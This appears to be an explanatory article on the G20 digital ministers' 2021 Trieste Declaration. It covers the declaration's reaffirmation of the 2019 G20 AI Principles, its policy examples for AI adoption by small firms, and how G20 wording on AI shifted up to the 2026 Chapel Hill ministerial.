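# The G20 Digital Ministers' Trieste Declaration of August 2021

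## The G20, its 2019 AI Principles and the Trieste meeting

The digital ministers of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of major economies, adopted the Trieste declaration in Trieste, Italy, on 5 August 2021. The declaration is a statement on digital policy and has no legal force. The text (G20, 2021) is 22 pages long with its annexes and covers the digital economy and digital government, including children's safety online and digital identity. In the section on artificial intelligence (AI), the ministers reaffirmed the AI principles that the G20 had agreed in 2019 and considered how start-ups and micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs, usually firms with fewer than 250 employees) could use AI.

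### How the G20 works

Finance ministers and central bankers from 19 countries and the European Union formed the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Heads of state and government began meeting in the same format in 2008. The African Union became a member only in 2023, so it was still a guest at Trieste. Members account for about 85 percent of world output, according to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The group includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, Japan and the large European economies, so a G20 text on AI has a wider reach than one from a group of rich democracies.

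The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat, and it decides by consensus. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), a stocktaking of the first full cycle of leaders' summits, reports that members want to keep it that way. One member holds the presidency for a year, hosts the meetings and draws up the agenda in consultation with the others. The previous and next hosts support it in an arrangement called the "troika". According to the G20's website, the presidency then passes to a country from a different regional grouping.

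A G20 presidency has considerable discretion, including over whom it invites. The US presidency's guest list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 leaves out South Africa, a full member, and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) report in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* that the list also omits the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the United Nations. A year earlier, members had broadly agreed in the South African review that these three bodies should remain part of the process.

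The G20 divides each year's work into two tracks. Finance ministries lead one, and the leaders' personal envoys, the "sherpas", oversee the other, which includes digital policy. *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs, counts seven working groups in the finance track and 15 in the sherpa track. The presidency writes an issues note on unfinished business and anything it wants to add. Officials from the members' ministries discuss the note in a working group with guest countries and international organisations. The group's chair then reports to the ministers' deputies, who review the results before the ministers meet. If the ministers agree on a text, they issue it as a ministerial declaration, and the leaders often include parts of it in their own declaration at the summit.

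A G20 declaration binds politically because every member has accepted it. Any government could have held out, so the others can later remind it of what it agreed to, and the next presidency can start from that wording. Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, argues that ministerial meetings on the same subject may also make members more likely to keep their leaders' promises. But members do not ratify G20 declarations, and the group cannot penalise a member that ignores one. Implementation depends on each state's political will, as CFR notes, although G20 agreements can still shape rules and norms. The Trieste text is not a treaty, even though the Italian G20 Presidency's announcement, *The Digital Ministers Approve a Declaration Identifying 12 Actions* (2021), describes members as "signing" it.

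When members cannot fully agree, the chair can publish a text in its own name. In 2019, the chairs of the G20 trade ministers' meeting published a separate statement on trade tensions, which they described as their own assessment of "broadly shared views". Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020), the host region's record of the event, reprints the statement. A chair's text carries less weight than an agreed declaration such as the Trieste one.

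### The AI principles of 2019

The principles that the ministers reaffirmed at Trieste originated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that had 36 members at the time. The OECD began policy work on AI in 2016. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy decided to convene a group of experts. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee worked the group's paper into a draft and approved it in March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

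An OECD Recommendation is not law either, but it comes with more formal procedures for implementation than a G20 text. The OECD expects governments that adhere to a Recommendation to do their best to carry it out, and in this case its Council told the digital policy committee to report on implementation after five years.

Six countries outside the OECD joined its members in adopting the principles. About two and a half weeks later, on 8 June 2019, G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, with AI on a G20 agenda for the first time. The Japan Times pointed out at the time that China and Russia had not adopted the OECD principles. In their Tsukuba statement (G20, 2019), the ministers committed to a "human-centered approach" to AI, meaning policy that puts people's rights and well-being first. They attached the G20 AI Principles as a non-binding annex to guide this approach. China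 and Russia thus accepted through the G20 a text they had not adhered to at the OECD, including its line on human rights and democratic values. This was presumably easier because they had no duty to report on progress.

The annex, which the G20 (2019) published with the statement, has two sections. Section 1 sets out what makes AI "trustworthy", and addresses mainly "AI actors", the people and organisations that deploy or operate AI systems:

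1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards results that benefit people and the planet, such as smaller inequalities and a protected environment.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights, and should build in safeguards such as the possibility of a human decision.
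3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get information plain enough to contest the outcome.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage of a system's life.
5. Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

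Section 2 addresses governments:

1. Investing in AI research and development. Governments should consider long-term public funding, and encourage private funding, for research and for open, representative datasets.
2. Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI. They should widen access to infrastructure and to ways of sharing data and know-how safely.
3. Shaping an enabling policy environment. They should consider controlled settings in which developers can test AI systems and scale them up, and should adapt existing rules where necessary.
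4. Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation. They should equip people with skills and support workers whom AI displaces.
5. International co-operation. They should share knowledge, promote common technical standards and develop comparable measures of AI research and use.

These ten items follow the OECD's wording almost word for word, but the G20 annex has none of the OECD's definitions, not even of an "AI system". It also omits the clauses that recommend carrying out the principles and the reminder that they form a whole. The OECD had asked governments to apply the second set of recommendations "with special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises", and the annex leaves those words out. In the body of the Tsukuba statement, the ministers instead gave "special attention" to international cooperation, developing countries and underrepresented populations.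 They did, however, want to encourage AI adoption by MSMEs, which they thought faced disproportionately high costs. Italy was therefore developing an existing G20 theme when it put small firms at the centre of the Trieste meeting two years later.

In the annex's opening line, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1, which are for people who build and run AI, but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which are for governments. In diplomatic usage, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without approving it. A ministry that deploys an AI system is also an AI actor, so Section 1 applies to it too. The difference in endorsement matters for reading the Trieste text because most of what a government can do for small firms, such as paying for training or letting them test products under relaxed rules, falls under Section 2.

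The leaders of the G20 (2019) did not repeat this distinction when they met in Osaka within three weeks, on 28 and 29 June. They welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles" as a single item, and most later accounts mention them that way. In 2020, the Saudi presidency followed with a collection of national policy examples.

The ministers at Trieste worked from the 2019 wording of the principles, which the G20 had copied from the OECD. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, when OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. The revised version covers AI-driven misinformation, for instance, and calls for mechanisms to override or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

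### The meeting in Trieste

Italy held the G20 presidency in 2021 and chose "People, Planet and Prosperity" as its priorities for the year. In the Trieste declaration, the ministers applied each priority to digital technology, which during the pandemic had supported jobs, health and schooling (People) and helped businesses keep going (Prosperity), and which could contribute to sustainability (Planet). Because of COVID-19, some ministers joined by video link while others came to Trieste. The pandemic also shaped the subject of the meeting, and the ministers subtitled their declaration "Leveraging Digitalisation for a Resilient, Strong, Sustainable and Inclusive Recovery".

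Talks had started in February, according to the Italian G20 Presidency's *The G20 Meeting in Trieste Will Focus on Innovation* (2021), a notice published two days before the meeting. They took place in the Digital Economy Task Force, the G20's body of officials for digital policy. The G20 ministers dated the task force to the German presidency of 2017, while the South African G20 Presidency says China convened it in 2016. Italy's ministries for economic development and technological innovation co-chaired it. Between February and June, the presidency also held an expert workshop on measuring the digital economy and public forums on connectivity, consumer protection and digital technology in production. The Italians described their approach as pragmatic, with members learning from one another's practice without trying to remove the differences between their legal systems. This helps explain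 why so much of what came out of Trieste consists of collected examples.

Giancarlo Giorgetti, the minister for economic development, and Vittorio Colao, the minister for technological innovation and digital transition, chaired the meeting. Anna Ascani, an undersecretary in Giorgetti's ministry, also attended. The sessions were split along the same lines as the ministries, with one strand on the digital economy, which covered AI for small firms, and one on digital government. The presidency emphasised digital identity in its advance notice and mentioned AI only as a tool that governments might use. It gave small firms more prominence in its announcement on the day.

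Six guest countries joined the G20 members in the task force's work. Brunei took part as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Democratic Republic of the Congo as chair of the African Union, and Rwanda as chair of the African Union's development partnership, NEPAD. The Netherlands and Singapore were guests for the year, and Spain is a permanent guest. Four international organisations served as "knowledge partners", the G20's term for bodies that supply analysis it has no staff to produce. They were the OECD and three United Nations bodies, UNESCO (education, science and culture), UNCTAD (trade and development) and UNIDO (industrial development). The OECD's contribution is the easiest to trace. It was the source of the AI principles, and it worked on the collections of practice on digital identity and on digital tools in public services.

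The ministers also agreed at Trieste to turn the task force into a Digital Economy Working Group. *The Declaration of G20 Digital Ministers* (2021), an account from Colao's ministry in the Italian government, calls the new group permanent, though the group's terms of reference have members review its status every three years. Whichever country holds the G20 presidency chairs the group and develops its agenda, subject to the members' consensus.

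A day later, on 6 August 2021, the G20 ministers for research and higher education adopted a separate declaration in Trieste. It could be confused with the digital ministers' declaration because its title is similar, "Leveraging Research, Higher Education and Digitalisation for a Strong, Sustainable, Resilient and Inclusive Recovery". The second G20 (2021) declaration covers skills, research ethics and shared digital infrastructure for science, and names only two knowledge partners, the OECD and UNESCO. In it, the ministers also supported a human-centred approach to AI based on the 2019 principles and undertook to explore how to develop those principles for research and universities. The policy examples for MSMEs and start-ups and the decision to create the working group come from the digital ministers' text of 5 August.

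## What the declaration says about AI and the rest of its agenda

The declaration has eleven numbered headings, eight on the digital economy and three on digital government. The Italian G20 Presidency counted twelve "actions" because it included the decision to create the working group. AI comes second, after the digitalisation of production, and its six paragraphs fill about a page. An annex of policy examples for small firms adds just over three pages.

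### The AI section

The G20 ministers made one outright commitment on AI. In the last sentence of the section, they promised to go on "advancing the implementation" of the G20 AI Principles, but they attached no measure, date or budget. The promise covers the principles as a whole, including the recommendations to governments that the ministers had only "taken note" of in 2019. On paper this is a small step forward, although in Osaka the leaders had already stopped treating the recommendations separately.

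The section opens with weaker wording than the ministers used in Tsukuba in 2019. There they committed to a human-centred approach to AI, whereas in Trieste they reaffirmed their "willingness" to commit to it and to put trustworthy AI into practice. The change could be read as a retreat, but it is probably loose drafting, since the same sentence refers back to what the G20 decided in 2019. The ministers also said they would build on the national policy examples collected under the Saudi presidency. That collection, the G20 Digital Economy Task Force's *Examples of AI*, noted that most national AI policies were very recent, and said governments could learn from each other and plan in advance how to evaluate their policies. The ministers adopted only the suggestion about learning from each other.

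The ministers wrote that few firms use AI and that small firms lag well behind large ones in both developing and using it, particularly in developing countries. They added that the number of AI start-ups and the share of women among entrepreneurs vary a good deal between G20 countries. They gave no figures, but they had picked a subject that many governments had neglected. The OECD's *National policies for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on how AI spreads through the economy, found that national strategies put more weight on developing AI than on getting firms to adopt it, and rarely targeted small firms directly.

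The ministers wrote that they "consider the specific needs of MSMEs and start-ups" when they design policy, which describes a practice without promising a new one. The leaders reused the phrase at their Rome summit that autumn, according to the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022), a monitoring study by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The ministers' sentence also says that AI should be human-centred, fair, transparent, robust, accountable, responsible, safe and secure, and should protect privacy. Most of these qualities come from the 2019 principles. The list omits explainability, human rights, the rule of law and democratic values, and the last three appear nowhere in the AI section. The ministers had no need to repeat them, because they had just reaffirmed the principles that contain them. Still, the sentence says the purpose of trustworthy AI is to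 encourage "competition, innovation, diversity and inclusion", so a ministry that read only this page would get a mostly economic idea of it.

The ministers "acknowledge" that small firms need more skilled staff, better use of data and easier access to finance. They say policies "could" help these firms obtain AI technology and work with large firms, and could open public contracts to start-ups, but the declaration does not oblige governments to do any of this.

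The ministers used the same permissive language for regulation, writing that governments "can" improve the business environment with AI rules and standards that suit small firms, and with regulatory sandboxes, where firms may test a product under supervision and with relaxed or adapted rules. The 2019 principles already included the idea of testing AI in a controlled setting, but did not use the word "sandbox". The ministers added that sandboxes can combine security, "social sustainability" and stronger protection of intellectual property.

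The OECD's *G20 Survey on Agile Approaches to the Regulatory Governance of Innovation* (2021) describes how such schemes work. Italy's scheme, Sperimentazione Italia, lets a company, university or start-up propose a pilot project that existing rules would block. Two ministries and any other authority concerned assess the proposal against set criteria and can grant a temporary exemption. If the authorities certify the results as positive, the government has 90 days to propose the rule changes that the activity needs. South Korea opened its sandbox in 2019 and approved 410 projects in the first two years.

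Eighteen governments answered the survey between March and July 2021, and fourteen of them reported using experiments or exemptions of this kind, so the ministers who endorsed sandboxes were mostly endorsing existing practice. But many of the schemes in the survey are for financial technology, and experience with those may not carry over to AI, which firms use in almost every industry. The answers are self-reported, and the OECD advised readers to interpret them with caution. The United States, India and Australia are not among the respondents.

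### Policy examples for small firms

The ministers "welcome" Annex 1, the policy examples on AI adoption by MSMEs and start-ups. It contains 17 types of measure in five groups:

- Skills. Managers need to know what AI can and cannot do, and workers need to learn to work with it. Governments could issue guidelines that address small firms as producers, service providers and users of AI.
- Data. Small firms may hold plenty of data but often lack the ability to organise and protect it. Governments could set public standards and provide infrastructure, such as data centres, for health data, research data and the data that developers use to train AI.
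- Finance. AI can cost a lot at the start and pay off late, which is hard on a firm with little cash. Governments could make it easier to borrow against intellectual property.
- Technology and networks. Small firms depend more than large ones on knowledge from outside. When governments buy AI, they could keep their requirements in proportion and cut paperwork, so that small suppliers can compete. Better access to specialised hardware is also in this group, which is the largest, with six measures.
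- Business environment. Small firms spend relatively more of their resources on administration. Governments could use sandboxes, or other flexible rules that focus on outcomes, designed with small firms in mind.

In the closing paragraph, the ministers recommended that governments share what they learn, for instance through the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. They also wanted governments to tell small firms about the G20 AI Principles. This is the annex's most direct link between the principles and the businesses expected to follow them.

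The annex has "policy examples" in its title, but it names no country that uses any of the measures and gives no costs or results. An official interested in lending against intellectual property cannot learn from it who has tried this or whether it worked. This is an odd omission, because the presidency wanted members to learn from one another's practice, and the OECD survey shows that naming countries was possible. The difference is probably that every member had to accept the declaration, including Annex 1, whereas the OECD published its survey with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of G20 members. It is much easier for members to agree on a general list of measures than on whose policies deserve copying.

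### AI elsewhere in the declaration

Three other passages concern AI. In the section on measurement, the ministers asked for better statistics on the spread of AI and its economic effects, and for indicators that countries could compare. They agreed on no indicators and only encouraged countries to share experience, because the technology was changing so fast. The lack of a common definition matters for the small-firm agenda. Surveys can count anything from a translation tool that a firm buys to a model that it trains itself as "using AI", so nobody can tell, across countries, whether the gap between small and large firms is closing.

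In the passage on children, the ministers named AI and internet-connected devices among the technologies that process children's data and so expose children to greater and more complex privacy risks. Under digital tools for public services, they listed "bias in algorithms" among the risks governments should manage, but they did not mention AI by name under any of the three headings on digital government.

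That is surprising, because Italy had emphasized AI in public services. The Italian Ministry of Economic Development (2021) had called AI "crucial" for handling large amounts of data and for services that anticipate citizens' needs. V20 (2021), a network concerned with the place of values in G20 policy, said the task force's assignment for the year was to explore AI for public services. It welcomed this assignment but saw an urgent need to overhaul the policy principles as well.

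The *G20 Compendium on the use of digital tools for public service continuity* (OECD, 2021), a separate report, contains most of the material on how public authorities use AI. It collects about 120 practices, most of them from the pandemic, including contact-tracing apps and AI for medical diagnosis, and reprints the G20 AI Principles at the back. The ministers welcomed the compendium but agreed on nothing specific about how a public authority should use AI.

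### What the G20's think tanks wanted

The ministers set no deadline for their AI commitment, did not ask members to report on what they had done to meet it, and created no G20 body for AI. (The G20 Research Group's *Ministers Responsible for the Digital Economy* lists a separate AI task force among the ministerial meetings of September 2025.) Some of the academics and researchers who advised the G20 in 2021 wanted much more than this.

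The most detailed proposal came from *Human-Centric AI* (Casalone, Floridi and colleagues, 2021), a brief for the T20, the G20's network of think tanks. Its six authors worked at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, the University of Oxford and IBM. It is dated September 2021, a month after Trieste, so the ministers were not rejecting it. But similar ideas were circulating in the T20's task force on digital technology. T20 Italy's undated *Preliminary findings and proposals by Task Force 4 on Digital Transformation* contains the same plan in two sentences. It also proposes a Digital Stability Board to shape global standards for data, AI and online platforms and to monitor whether they are applied.

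Casalone and colleagues wanted the G20 to set up an agency, "G20-AI", with an independent ethics committee, a shared glossary and a common set of indicators. Each government would first rate its current use of AI separately for each value, such as transparency or fairness, and for each function of the state, such as health care or education. It would then choose a target level and write a plan with milestones and named owners. One indicator of transparency would be whether a government publishes the data used to train its algorithms. The agency would set timelines for all members.

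The brief partly overlaps with the Trieste declaration in recommending that governments endorse the OECD principles, spend more on education and learn from countries that are further ahead. But it is about how states use and regulate AI, which the ministers barely touched, and it does not discuss small firms, which were the ministers' main subject. The two also differ in what they aim to measure. The ministers wanted to know how many firms use AI, while the brief's indicators would rate the conduct of governments.

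The plan would have given outsiders something to check, which the Trieste text does not. But the G20 seems unlikely to adopt it. The group has no permanent staff, and the brief does not explain who would pay for an agency or why governments as different as China's and Germany's would let it rate them on fairness.

### The rest of the agenda

The ministers were more specific about protecting children online, which they agreed to include among the G20's digital priorities for the first time. They adopted a set of principles on it as Annex 2. Like the AI principles, these are not binding and come from an OECD Recommendation. But most of them state what governments "should" do, while Annex 1 has hardly any language of this kind. For example, governments should regularly assess the effects of their laws, provide remedies for children harmed online, and define when companies may be liable.

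Connectivity is the only policy area with a target date. The ministers reaffirm their commitment to close gaps in internet access, but they only "encourage the goal of promoting" universal and affordable access by 2025.

The ministers were even more careful about data crossing borders. Japan had introduced the slogan "data free flow with trust" in 2019. Inc42's *Can’t Allow Free Flow Of Data Across Countries* reports that India's trade minister refused to support it the following year, calling the concept not "well understood". India's objection may well explain why the ministers at Trieste did little more than acknowledge OECD work on what national approaches have in common.

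The ministers committed to strengthening their policies for digitalising industry, and noted that digital technology can save energy but also uses a lot of it. They promised action to educate consumers, especially vulnerable ones. They also discussed using blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant record, to trace goods. For cities, they recommended using public purchasing to encourage innovation.

In the part on digital government, the ministers insisted that people who cannot or do not want to use online services should keep access to traditional ones. They applied this to digital identity too, arguing that nobody can meaningfully consent to a digital ID without an alternative. *Cautious G20 digital declaration recognizes digital ID's importance* (2021), in the trade publication Biometric Update, said the ministers seemed to be "playing catch-up" with industry and content to go on learning.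 That criticism fits the declaration's verbs, which are mostly "acknowledge", "support" and "welcome". Colao was bolder in public and called for digital identities that work across sectors and national borders. India's minister reported that 1.29 billion people already had the country's Aadhaar identity. Yet some of the declaration's apparent caution protects citizens, and a more enthusiastic text might have left those protections out.

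Under the last numbered heading, on agile regulation, the ministers extended the case for sandboxes beyond AI. They recognised the OECD survey and took note of an invitation to join Agile Nations, a network of seven governments, including Italy's, that cooperate on rules for new technology. They added that flexible rules should not neglect anyone's rights.

### The working group and the handover to Indonesia

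Colao described the new Digital Economy Working Group as the crowning achievement of the talks, according to a Xinhua report carried by India TV (2021). Under its modest terms of reference, in Annex 3, the group is to share information, seek "an understanding on policies" and follow up earlier commitments, without duplicating the work of other G20 bodies. It must meet at least twice a year and report annually to leaders, ministers and sherpas, "as appropriate". The annual report is the closest thing to a reporting duty in the declaration, but it covers the group's own activities, not what each government does at home. The terms of reference do not mention AI.

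The ministers also welcomed a proposal from Indonesia, which would hold the next presidency, to continue discussing recovery from the pandemic, digital skills and literacy, and cross-border data flows. The proposal did not list AI as a subject. Indonesia could still add it to the agenda, since it was to work "on the basis of this Declaration" and would chair the group, but the ministers left that choice to Indonesia and the other members.

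## How G20 wording on AI changed from 2019 to 2026

Reading the G20's AI passages in order shows which ideas lasted, what each host added and who borrowed from whom. It shows much less about motives, because members negotiate in private. A word may disappear because a government objected to it or because an official wanted a shorter paragraph. A phrase may also stay in the text for years without any ministry acting on it.

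Diplomats treat "support" and "commit to" as stronger than "acknowledge" and "take note of." The table lists the verbs that ministers and leaders used for the G20 AI Principles in seven texts.

| Year | Text | Verb applied to the principles | New emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ministers' statement, Tsukuba | "support" the principles for AI actors, "take note of" the recommendations to governments | Human-centred approach |
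| 2019 | Leaders' declaration, Osaka | "welcome" | Both sections treated as one item |
| 2020 | Ministers' declaration, Saudi presidency | "support", "each commit to advance" | National policy examples |
| 2021 | Ministers' declaration, Trieste | "commit to further advancing the implementation" | Small firms and start-ups |
| 2021 | Leaders' declaration, Rome | "will advance the implementation" | Small firms, now in the leaders' own promise |
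| 2023 | Leaders' declaration, New Delhi | "reaffirm our commitment to" | International governance, "pro-innovation" regulation |
| 2026 | Ministers' statement, Chapel Hill | "acknowledge" | AI in public services, national sovereignty |

### From Riyadh to Rome

The digital ministers of the G20 (2020) met online under the Saudi presidency on 22 July 2020. They supported both sections of the AI principles, whereas in Tsukuba they had only taken note of the section for governments. Each member also committed to advance the principles, though only "in accordance with national priorities". At Trieste the ministers dropped the word "each", which makes it harder to hold any one government to the commitment, but they also removed the proviso about national priorities, which any government could have used as an excuse.

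The Saudi presidency's annex of policy examples is arranged under the ten items of 2019. Governments chose policies that were meant to advance the principles or did so in practice, and the OECD helped with the stocktaking. Under human-centred values, for instance, the annex lists ethics principles, guidelines for governments that use AI, and self-assessment guides. Under research, it lists national strategies, research centres, and grants for projects that could include small firms. The entries on robustness and accountability are thinner and consist mostly of guidelines and encouragement for research into practical tools. A note says that G20 countries do not necessarily endorse any of the policies.

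Italy reused this format a year later for a single problem, the slow spread of AI among small firms. The ministers "welcomed" the Italian annex but had only "noted" the Saudi one.

Two other parts of the Trieste text have Saudi precedents. In 2020 the ministers had mentioned regulatory sandboxes as a general tool of digital policy, and the Italians then applied them to AI. The ministers had also welcomed further discussion about turning the digital task force into a working group. The AI section from Trieste omits their 2020 warning that AI could affect jobs, critical systems, security and human rights.

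The leaders of the G20 (2021) met in Rome on 30 and 31 October 2021, less than three months after Trieste. In their one paragraph on AI, they promised to advance the implementation of the principles "while considering the specific needs of MSMEs and start-ups". They almost certainly took this clause from the digital ministers, whose wording is nearly identical. Both texts then give the same four aims in the same order: competition, innovation, diversity and inclusion. The leaders also welcomed the Trieste annex by name.

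The leaders made one important change by turning a practice the ministers had described into a promise, which outsiders can at least try to monitor. But they left out the sandboxes, the list of qualities that trustworthy AI should have, and the material on skills, data and finance.

The leaders were firmer than the ministers on connectivity, saying they "will promote" universal and affordable access by 2025, but they only "acknowledged" the Trieste principles on protecting children online. They welcomed the new working group and invited the digital ministers to continue their discussions "as appropriate".

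### Four presidencies, 2022 to 2025

In the working group's first year, the digital ministers met in Bali on 1 September 2022 but could not agree on a declaration. Three weeks later, Indonesia's minister explained in a letter that, without consensus, the presidency would issue a chair's summary (G20, 2022). Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and the war prevented ministers from agreeing on texts at most G20 ministerial meetings that year, probably including this one.

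AI was not a priority in Bali. The UK government's *Minister Collins statement following G20 Digital Ministers' Meeting* lists the subjects as skills, connectivity and the free flow of data with trust, much as Indonesia had proposed at Trieste. The leaders did agree on a declaration in November, and TASS, the Russian news agency, reported that its passages on digital policy covered disinformation, cyber threats, online abuse and data flows. The first presidency after Trieste therefore set aside the subject of AI in small firms, and the Italian text did not start a steady programme.

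OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the Bali summit, and AI soon returned to the G20 agenda, though not immediately among the digital ministers. When they met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023, their headings were still digital innovation and inclusion, skills, and security (G20, 2023). They agreed unanimously on everything but one paragraph, which India issued as a chair's summary. Other G20 documents that year also used a chair's summary for the war in Ukraine.

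Three weeks later, in New Delhi, the leaders gave AI its own heading. They reaffirmed their commitment to the 2019 principles and listed what governments and developers must address, including human rights, explainability, fairness, bias and human oversight. That list is longer than the one from Trieste and restores several items the ministers had left out there. The leaders also promised to discuss international AI governance further and to take a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, a phrase the US presidency used again in 2026.

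Brazil shifted the focus to inequality. The G20 digital ministers (2024), meeting in Maceió on 13 September 2024, discussed AI "for inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction". In Rio de Janeiro that November, the leaders kept much of the New Delhi paragraph and added a reference to the United Nations' role in AI cooperation.

South Africa gave small firms their own heading again in 2025. The digital ministers' meeting in Cape Town had four priorities, including the potential of MSMEs and "equitable, inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable" AI. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which records what "the meeting" acknowledged and encouraged, rather than an agreed declaration by "we, the ministers". The most likely reason is the dispute between the United States and South Africa. The US government stayed away from much of that year's G20, and no text could speak for all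 members without it. The statement also mentions the UN's Global Digital Compact only as far as countries take part in it, which hints at disagreement over substance.

Leaders at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 adopted a declaration over the objections of the United States, which boycotted the meeting. The declaration therefore carries less weight than one that every member accepted. The United States held the next G20 presidency.

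The G20 does not appear to have updated its annex to match the OECD's revised principles, which came out four months before the Maceió meeting. Governments that accepted the principles only through the G20, as China and Russia did, therefore have the older version. Brazil took up misinformation, one of the OECD's additions, but under a separate priority on the integrity of information online.

### Chapel Hill, September 2026

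The US presidency replaced the digital economy ministers' meeting with an "Innovation Ministerial", which the Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The ministers adopted a six-part statement and a separate set of principles for emerging technologies. *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes members as overcoming political differences to reach consensus.

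It is less clear which members joined this consensus. The G20 (2026) text opens with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", while the ministers at Trieste called themselves "the G20 Digital Ministers". The longer wording would fit a meeting that some members missed. South Africa is not on the guest list for the Miami summit, and China's embassy had not said beforehand whether China would attend.

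The statement has one sentence on the principles that Trieste reaffirmed. In it the ministers "acknowledge" the G20's earlier work on AI, "including the G20 AI Principles". They do not commit to those principles or promise to implement them, but they do "support" the new ones, which the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) sets out as 24 aims covering research, commercialisation and adoption. That document does not mention AI by name or refer to the 2019 principles. Neither text withdraws the older principles, so we cannot conclude that the ministers have dropped them. But "acknowledge" is weaker than "commit", which makes the principles easier for a government to ignore.

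At Chapel Hill, the ministers also shortened the long list of qualities they had wanted from AI at Trieste to "secure and trustworthy", and they used that pair throughout. Some of the older ideas remain elsewhere in the text. The ministers still write of "human-centric" innovation, promise respect for "fundamental freedoms", and count privacy and "transparent institutional accountability" among the conditions for using AI in government. They mention fairness in connection with competition and payment for creators, but not as a quality of AI systems. They do not mention explainability, bias or human rights.

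Sandboxes, however, have a larger role in the Carolina Principles than in the Trieste Declaration. At Trieste, the ministers thought sandboxes could help firms experiment. The Carolina Principles include flexible sandboxes, exemptions from selected rules, and faster approval of pilot projects, on the grounds that supervised settings carry less risk. They also call on governments to use what they learn from these tests to write or revise regulations. Italy's own scheme already worked roughly like this in 2021, so the American and Italian approaches to sandboxes are close.

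Small firms also recur, but in a different role. The Trieste Declaration presents them as late adopters that need skills, data and money to use AI. The Chapel Hill statement mentions them once, saying that open standards help them trade internationally, and the Carolina Principles mention them once, as a link between laboratories and the market. The ministers now want to encourage public authorities to adopt AI instead. They plan to pick promising uses of AI in public services, run pilots, measure the results and expand what works. The Trieste Declaration barely covers AI in public services.

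The wording differs most on regulation. At Trieste, the ministers wanted AI rules and standards that suit small firms. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and "focus any new regulation on novel considerations" that current law cannot handle. They should also weigh what society loses when it adopts a technology late or not at all. Both documents call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". Three years earlier, the leaders had wanted to work together on international governance.

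Although the direction changed, the commitments in the Carolina Principles are about as soft as those of 2021. Every item follows the words "We aim to", many include "where appropriate", and none has a deadline.

### The argument over the American approach

Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The administration's public argument is mainly about growth. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the consensus statement "gives entrepreneurs the confidence to invest in their ideas".

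The Carolina Principles contain a better argument. Regulators of medicine or transport already know the risks in their field and have the power to enforce rules, so a second layer of AI law may duplicate existing rules. Caution also causes harm that governments rarely count, for example when patients go without a good diagnostic tool because their hospital waits three years for permission to use it.

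Canada signalled before the meeting that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety. Stan (2026) makes a more general criticism in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The G20 cannot create a regulator, but national governments cite its language when they act at home, and an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech. A country that wants to avoid regulating AI can therefore point to the G20. Stan adds that in the same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Board is the kind of multilateral body whose growth Washington opposes.

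These objections came before the ministers had finished their text, and they apply more to the American request than to the final version. The statement and the principles don't ban new institutions, and the European Union can argue that its existing AI law covers novel matters. The American argument is weakest for general-purpose models, which people use for medicine, coding and advice, because no single regulator is responsible for them. The phrase "novel considerations" leaves room for rules on such models but puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes them.

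### The working group and the Miami summit

Neither Chapel Hill text mentions the Digital Economy Working Group, and much of its subject matter went to the Innovation Ministerial. This fits a broader cutback in the G20's work. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that Washington had stripped much of the substance from the agenda and saw the summit chiefly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The working group's supposedly permanent status evidently did little to protect it, though a later host could revive it under the existing terms of reference.

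The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), produced with the G20 Research Group, lists three themes: economic growth, affordable energy, and innovation through technology. The third includes support for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. In early December Marat Berdyev, Russia's ambassador for G20 affairs, said that the draft declaration was well advanced but that members still disagreed, notably on trade, according to *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия* (2026) by the state news agency RIA Novosti. He did not mention AI as a point of disagreement. If the leaders borrow from their ministers' text, as they usually do, the Chapel Hill wording is the obvious source for whatever they agree on AI.

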